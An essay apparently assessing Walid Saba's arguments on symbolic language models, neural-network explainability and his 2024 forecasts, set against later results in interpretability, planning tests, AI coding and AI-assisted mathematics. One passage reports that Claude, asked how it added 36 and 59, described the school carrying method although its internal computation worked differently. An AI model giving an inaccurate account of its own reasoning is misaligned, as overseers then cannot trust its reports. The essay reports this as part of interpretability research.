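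Someone would still have to match each language's words to the shared concepts, and what people can sensibly say differs between languages. English speakers say *heavy smoker*, French speakers say *gros fumeur* (big smoker) and German speakers say *starker Raucher* (strong smoker). All the sample sentences in Saba's papers on symbolic language models are in English, so he has not yet tested the claim of language independence.

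### Who decides what is sensible

The structure depends on the answers in the table, and one doubtful answer can undo it. For example, people speak of an articulate essay, but an essay cannot be hungry. If "essay" is added to the table, the set of things that can be articulate no longer lies inside the set of things that can be hungry, and humans no longer fall under living things. Saba could reply that only the writer is articulate, and that listeners supply the writer as they supply the person at the corner table. But a program can do that only if it already knows that essays cannot be articulate, which is what the table was meant to establish.

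One of Saba's own tests raises the same difficulty. Asked what "informed" describes in "Mary gave a very informed talk", GPT-4 answered that it describes the talk. Saba marks this wrong because only Mary can be informed. If he is right, people's use of a phrase does not show that its adjective applies to its noun, so someone has to go through ordinary phrases and decide which to take literally.

In 2007 Saba made these decisions himself for about a million pairs, but now he asks a language model. He gave GPT-4 sentences with a gap, such as "Das Kapital was a very [MASK] book", and asked for 25 plausible words to fill it. Its answers included "influential", "controversial" and "scholarly". This is consistent with his new view, though he calls it ironic, because he accepts that language models have learned how people talk. But using GPT-4 limits what he gains in explainability. A person could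 read in the ontology that books can be influential, but the reason for the entry would be that GPT-4 had produced it.

He asked for things people do to a car, a computer and a couch. In the lists he prints, the car and the computer have 12 of their 25 verbs in common, while the couch shares only "assemble" with either. This is promising in one way, because it fits his conclusion that cars and computers belong on one branch and couches on another, all under some wider type such as artifact.

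But step 4 of the procedure requires knowing what people cannot sensibly say, and the lists do not show this. "Clean" and "sell" appear for the couch but not for the car, although people clean and sell cars too. A researcher could instead ask a model for a yes or no on every pair and check a sample against human judgements. A million such questions would be cheap today. Saba's papers do not report an experiment of this kind.

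Saba has also changed how he compares concepts. In 2023 he gave each property a weight for how typical it is, and scored the similarity of two concepts by averaging 1 − |w₁ − w₂| over the properties they share. If "popularity" has weight 0.75 for a book and 0.72 for a publication, and "controversy" 0.73 and 0.71, the result is (0.97 + 0.98)/2 = 0.975. The formula leaves out properties that the two concepts do not share. A car and a couch would score 1 along a dimension where they shared only one verb, if that verb had the same weight for both.

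The 2024 paper offers better measures, including weighted Jaccard similarity, which divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones and so counts differences too. With all weights equal, the lists from 2023 would give a similarity of 1/49 (about 0.02) for the car and the couch, and 12/38 (about 0.32) for the car and the computer. The weights are still a weak point, since all eight verbs in the paper's sample for "automobile", from "driving" to "chasing", have the weight 0.93.

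Saba says early in that paper that his symbolic vectors outperform current ones on a well-known test of word similarity. Later he writes that he is still experimenting with such tests, and he gives no scores. To show that the method could also generate text, he gives the example "I enjoyed the interesting reading of the new book." He says the work is at an early stage and leaves the use of the ontology in reasoning for another time. He has not yet presented a working symbolic language model, so nobody can compare one with the systems it is meant to replace.

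### Whether neural networks can be explained

Saba wants symbols partly because he thinks nobody will ever be able to explain a neural network. His fullest statement of this is Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the blog post that seems to date from 2022. He argues in three steps:

1. There is no explanation without semantics. (He takes this from a 2020 paper by Kieran Browne and Ben Swift.)
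2. There is no semantics unless one can take a composed meaning apart again.
3. Neural networks combine their inputs in a way that nobody can reverse.

The third step is the loss of structure, which he had also described in 2021. His example is a unit with two inputs and two weights. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give the output 0.87, so he concludes that nobody can explain that output.

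But nobody has to work backwards from the output, because in a real network the weights are fixed and a program can record the inputs. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs 1.2 and 0.9, the first input contributed 0.60 and the second 0.27. A symbolic program, too, can explain a result only because it keeps a record of the steps that led to it. In his 2024 Communications of the ACM post *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, Saba names the computation graph as one structure that can hold these steps. The software that trains neural networks routinely builds such a graph.

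A better objection is that people cannot interpret the recorded numbers. Browne and Swift thought researchers would have to extract meaning from the hidden layers or "concede defeat", and Saba recommended conceding. But he accepted in the same post that groups of units often represent something recognisable, such as a cat's whiskers. Experiments would therefore have to determine whether researchers can find these groups and show what they do.

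Researchers at Anthropic did this for some cases in March 2025. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many units correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that units for Texas were active as an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This explanation is in terms of meaning, and it correctly predicted the effect of a change. It contradicts Saba's claim that such explanations are impossible in principle, and his 2024 description of progress in this field as "fantasy". It does not show that researchers can explain most of what a network does, since the Anthropic team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

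The second step of Saba's argument relies on Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thoughts have parts which recombine. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they held that neural networks could not account for this. Saba says nobody has answered them. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, rejects the supposed conflict between networks and this kind of recombination. He thinks neural networks have not yet met a harder challenge, which is to bring many thoughts into one consistent and coherent body that rests on few principles.

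In the post of autumn 2024, Saba imagined two robots doing arithmetic. One knows the rules of addition and multiplication, while the other has learned from examples and answers 3 × (5 + 2) by looking up the most similar case it has seen. He argued that only the first can explain its answer or handle any new sum. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude did something between the two when it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, partly from memorised sums of single digits, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

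## Forecasts and tests of 2024, and results since

Saba made his most definite predictions about language models in two short texts from 2024. In *What Are Large Language Models?*, published by the Institute for Experiential AI on 16 April, he answered questions left over from a talk at Northeastern and made forecasts about software, science and investment. His blog post for Communications of the ACM, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, appeared in September, shortly after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. In it he reported three tests and concluded that systems of this kind would never reason at a high level.

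### Software and scientific discovery

When an audience member asked about automated software development, Saba answered that language models could only aid programmers. "We can NEVER fully automate software development," he wrote, explaining that he meant having an AI find a novel solution to a novel problem from scratch. He said a model could only retrieve existing components and stitch them together. He told another questioner, who worked at the German Aerospace Center, that this was because models turn code into vectors, which can only be compared for similarity. He concluded that a model could find code similar to what a programmer wants, but could not work out what a program does.

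When asked where mathematical reasoning by AI would be in two to five years, Saba called talk of an AI software engineer "silly" and the idea that language models could contribute to scientific discovery "science fiction".

At Anthropic, which has published the most detailed figures, AI now does far more than aid programmers. The company reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures "time horizons", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation.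 Looking up similar code could hardly be enough for a model to complete work that takes a professional more than three days. Saba's premise about vectors is also wrong, because each layer of a neural network computes new vectors from the old ones and does not just compare them.

Saba defined full automation by whether an AI can solve a problem that nobody has solved before, not by how much work is left for people. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. The company estimates, relying on ratings by its models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Saba could cite this human involvement to argue that the work is not "fully" automated, but it does not settle the matter under his own definition.

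The clearest answer comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No model could have retrieved these solutions, because they did not yet exist. Both came less than three years after Saba's answer, early in the period he had been asked about.

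Saba wrote that novel solutions need human intuition, but allowed that people might some day give an AI intuition and true creativity, which he considered science fiction at the time. He could now say that someone has built such an AI. It would be harder for him to say that an AI found these results without intuition, since he had said that finding them required it.

Saba might also credit added tools. In April he warned against confusing a chatbot with the language model inside it, since the chat system also keeps track of the conversation and processes the model's predictions. He expected "true AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be a "modular society of mind", an idea he took from Marvin Minsky, in which specialised modules each do one job, some of them using logic. A language model that works with a proof checker looks a little like this,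 because the checker is a symbolic program, but the checker only accepts or rejects a proof that something else has to find. In the September post Saba assigned pattern recognition, as in images, to neural networks, and planning and inference to other modules.

### The investment bubble

Saba's financial forecast, that the AI bubble would burst "soon", has held up better, although he gave no more precise date. He wrote that investors had put $50 billion into AI start-ups over the previous few years and got only $3 billion in return, but he did not name the studies behind these figures. He also feared another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, as in the 1970s and late 1980s.

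AI shares did fall sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, which was close to Saba's complaint. They also worried that the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

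There has been no AI winter so far. On 4 December the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, about 50% higher than when Saba published his forecast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. More than a billion people use AI. The spending could still prove excessive, and a deeper crash would support Saba's view of the investors, but it would not show that he was right about the models, since people can overpay for a technology that works.

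He also forecast that "more sound technology" would replace language models. He gave no date for this either, so nobody can call it wrong yet. When someone asked how long language models based on symbolic reasoning would take, he said he hoped it would not be long, because he was working on them. The strongest models of December 2026 are still neural networks.

### The argument for "never"

The September post explains why Saba thought that more data and larger models would not help. It draws a general principle from the two imagined robots, one with rules for arithmetic and one with examples. To generalise to new cases, a system must understand the process behind them, and a system that understands a process can explain it. He then lists five limits that he attributes to the architecture of neural networks:

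- they deal only in values, so they cannot tell apart two descriptions of the same thing;
- they cannot make meaningful predictions about cases unlike their training data;
- they can judge whether two things are similar, but not whether they are the same thing;
- they cannot reason with quantified variables, as in "for every x there is some y";
- they spread a computation over so many small features that nobody can explain it.

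Computer-checked mathematics is strong evidence against the fourth item. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for every whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of it. Dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the agents had to write a very long chain of statements about quantified variables, and the checker would have rejected any step that did not follow.

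Many philosophers hold that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system understands, and no benchmark result will refute them. They can accept all this and still deny that the agents understood anything. Saba cannot easily do the same, because he wrote that true generalisation requires fully understanding the underlying theory. If a model solves problems unlike any in its training data, he has to grant that it understands them or give up the link between generalisation and understanding. He could also argue that the new problems were not so different from the old ones, but that is hard to maintain about a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for over 160 years.

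Other researchers have continued to look for limits in the architecture. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* reports on a February 2026 study that argues the design of current language models may not support the reasoning needed for human-level AI. This claim is more cautious than Saba's, and the mathematical results came months later.

### Sliding tiles

Saba's evidence on planning came from a puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, in which the player slides neighbouring tiles into the one empty square until they are in a given order. He wrote that GPT-4o and o1 never reached the final position and that even their intermediate steps were "nonsensical". He added that a monkey making random moves would probably do better, given enough time, and that a child could solve the puzzle in a few minutes.

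He did not say how many times he ran the test. He told readers that any other starting and final positions would give the same result. But sliding tiles can reach only half of the 362,880 possible arrangements from any start, so a reader who tests this with two random positions has an even chance of setting an impossible task.

The failure itself is believable. Ernest Davis, the main author of the Winograd schemas, tested an early version of o1 that same month on 105 science and mathematics problems. He found it much better than GPT-4 had been a year earlier but still far from perfect, and it often failed problems that involved spatial reasoning (Davis, 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*).

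A more careful study a year later still found the puzzle difficult for language models. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models the same 50 solvable boards and did not let them run code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included three worked examples of a simple search and about 8% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board, and a small Llama model solved none. Most failures by these two models were illegal moves.

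One of the study's examples shows how small such a failure can be. The starting board was:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| (empty) | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |

The model listed 18 tiles to slide. The first seven moves were legal, but the eighth was not, because tile 1 was not next to the empty square. The researchers pointed out the illegal move, told the model that the shortest solution from there had 12 moves, and let it continue. It solved the board in 12 moves by sliding tile 6 and then following the rest of its original list. The original plan had been missing only that one move, so the model had lost track of the board rather than chosen moves at random.

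Schepanowski and Ling also ran a test with a result more favourable to Saba. They tracked the board for the models, listed the legal moves at each turn and asked them only to choose one. With up to 50 moves allowed, no model solved a single puzzle. Some went in loops, and others chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal. The models were given only their previous move, so they had to plan afresh at each turn, which may partly explain the failures.

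Results on other planning problems are much better. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a well-established symbolic planner, on standard problems. It reports that the models produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps and rearranged as many as 477 blocks into required stacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the same model that solved one sliding puzzle out of 50, so its planning was very uneven, but a system whose architecture ruled out planning could not have produced these plans.

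Language models can often solve the sliding puzzle, too, if they can write a search program, as Schepanowski and Ling acknowledge. Saba could fairly say that the program then does the searching, though the model still has to recognise that the puzzle needs a search and write correct code for it. Whether this counts as planning by the model matters for his theory of the mind, but much less for people who use the model to get a plan.

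Researchers have also made the puzzle a more exact test. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) uses 320 boards, some with blocked squares, whose shortest solutions take exactly 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Adding up each tile's distance from its goal gives a minimum number of moves, because each move shifts one tile by one square. A board with a total of 30 therefore needs at least 30 moves. Researchers can use these boards to find the solution length at which a model's plans begin to fail, which a single puzzle cannot show.

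### Barcelona and the ancient capital of Portugal

The other two tests concern language. Saba asked about John, who wants to know where the ancient capital of Portugal is. That city is Guimarães, but John may not know this, so it does not follow that he wants to know where Guimarães is. Saba used his argument from extension and intension to predict that neural networks will "always fail" here.

The Barcelona sentence tests copredication, the use of one word in one sentence for several kinds of thing. The speaker recalls visiting Barcelona when it beat Real Madrid and was about to vote on independence. "Barcelona" here refers to the city the speaker visited, the football team that won, and the residents who were preparing to vote. Saba reported that all the models he tested identified the geographical location as the winner and the voter. He did not name the models or print their answers.

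Saba had described similar tests in more detail in a 2023 conference paper. In one, he asked GPT to list the entities "mentioned" in a sentence that began "The city of Barcelona celebrated on Sunday", with the type of each. GPT listed the city of Barcelona as a geographic location, and Saba marked it wrong for leaving out the football club and the citizens. But the sentence mentions neither of them, and it calls Barcelona a city. GPT could have given this answer whether or not it knew who had played the match. Asking who beat Real Madrid would have been a better test.

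GPT did fail another question in that paper. In the question's example, a wet newspaper has fallen off the table, and the speaker's favourite newspaper has fired its editor. Saba asked whether "my favorite newspaper" could be replaced by "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table". GPT answered that it could, and wrote a sentence in which the wet newspaper fires the editor.

Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, extended these tests to sentences about a copy of *Das Kapital* that someone bought and that influenced revolutions, and about a dinner that everyone enjoyed but that took forever to prepare. He argued that a model will always look impressive when prompted to write, and that the proper test is to give it a text and ask what it means. His practical concern is programs that turn text into a database. If the database records that a physical book influenced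 revolutions, it may give wrong answers later. It is reasonable to require a database to distinguish the physical book from its contents, but a model could fail to do this and still understand the sentence.

This draft does not name the model Saba tested, and its closing sections contain only the words "To be written". Some of the marking is also doubtful. In one example, John knows Maria, who is a dancer, and Saba rejects the conclusion that John knows a dancer because John may not be aware that she is one. But knowing a dancer only requires knowing someone who dances. Saba has confused knowing a person with knowing a fact about her.

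In the September post, he argued that no model could ever handle copredication, because the possible combinations are infinite and so will always lie outside the training data. But these combinations follow regular patterns. Speakers use the names of many cities, such as Madrid and Liverpool, for the place, its team and its people, and someone who knows this pattern can apply it to a city they have just heard of. Saba's own semantic rules rely on such patterns.

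No one seems to have independently tested the models of 2025 and 2026 on copredication. Saba's examples show that some earlier models made mistakes, but not how often. They cannot support a claim that every later model will fail, which one later model could refute by answering well.

### General intelligence and risk

Saba has never said that machines as intelligent as people are impossible. Saba (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reviewed the book of that name by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can engineer a mind because it is a complex system that no mathematics can model. He found much of their argument convincing but objected to the conclusion. "Never", he wrote, "is a very long time", and mathematicians may yet discover the mathematics that minds require. The notes to MLST's *Dr. WALID SABA* (2022), a podcast episode from the same month, also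 describe him as optimistic about this.

Saba also objected to Landgrebe and Smith, following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, that people can build systems they do not understand. His example was programs that rewrite themselves while running, which run on ordinary computers although nobody can predict their behaviour in general. Less than two years later he used "never" himself, though only about neural networks. He opened the September post with McCarthy again, this time to warn that AI built by empirical methods would be a mystery to its own designers. But McCarthy had allowed that such methods might succeed in building "some kind of an AI", and Saba's objection to Landgrebe and Smith applies here too, because being unable to fully explain a neural network does not show that it cannot reason.

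Saba thinks general intelligence would need several kinds of logic, including modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary. It would also need basic knowledge in symbolic form, for example that a glove in a bag is wherever the bag is. Like Landgrebe and Smith, he considers language a prerequisite. He does not think a machine needs feelings, and he told the podcast's hosts that AI should solve practical problems and that nobody should expect to build robots that understand love.

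The dangers he has written about come mostly from relying on untrustworthy systems. He has warned that language models pick up bias from their training data and produce text without regard to whether it is true, and he predicted in April 2024 that people would not rely on their answers in critical systems. He has also warned repeatedly about hype and wasted money. He ends the September post by calling the attempt to reduce the mind to the training methods of neural networks "folly and potentially harmless", where he presumably meant "harmful". He does not seem to have published a view on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, or a reply to the results of 2025 and 2026.
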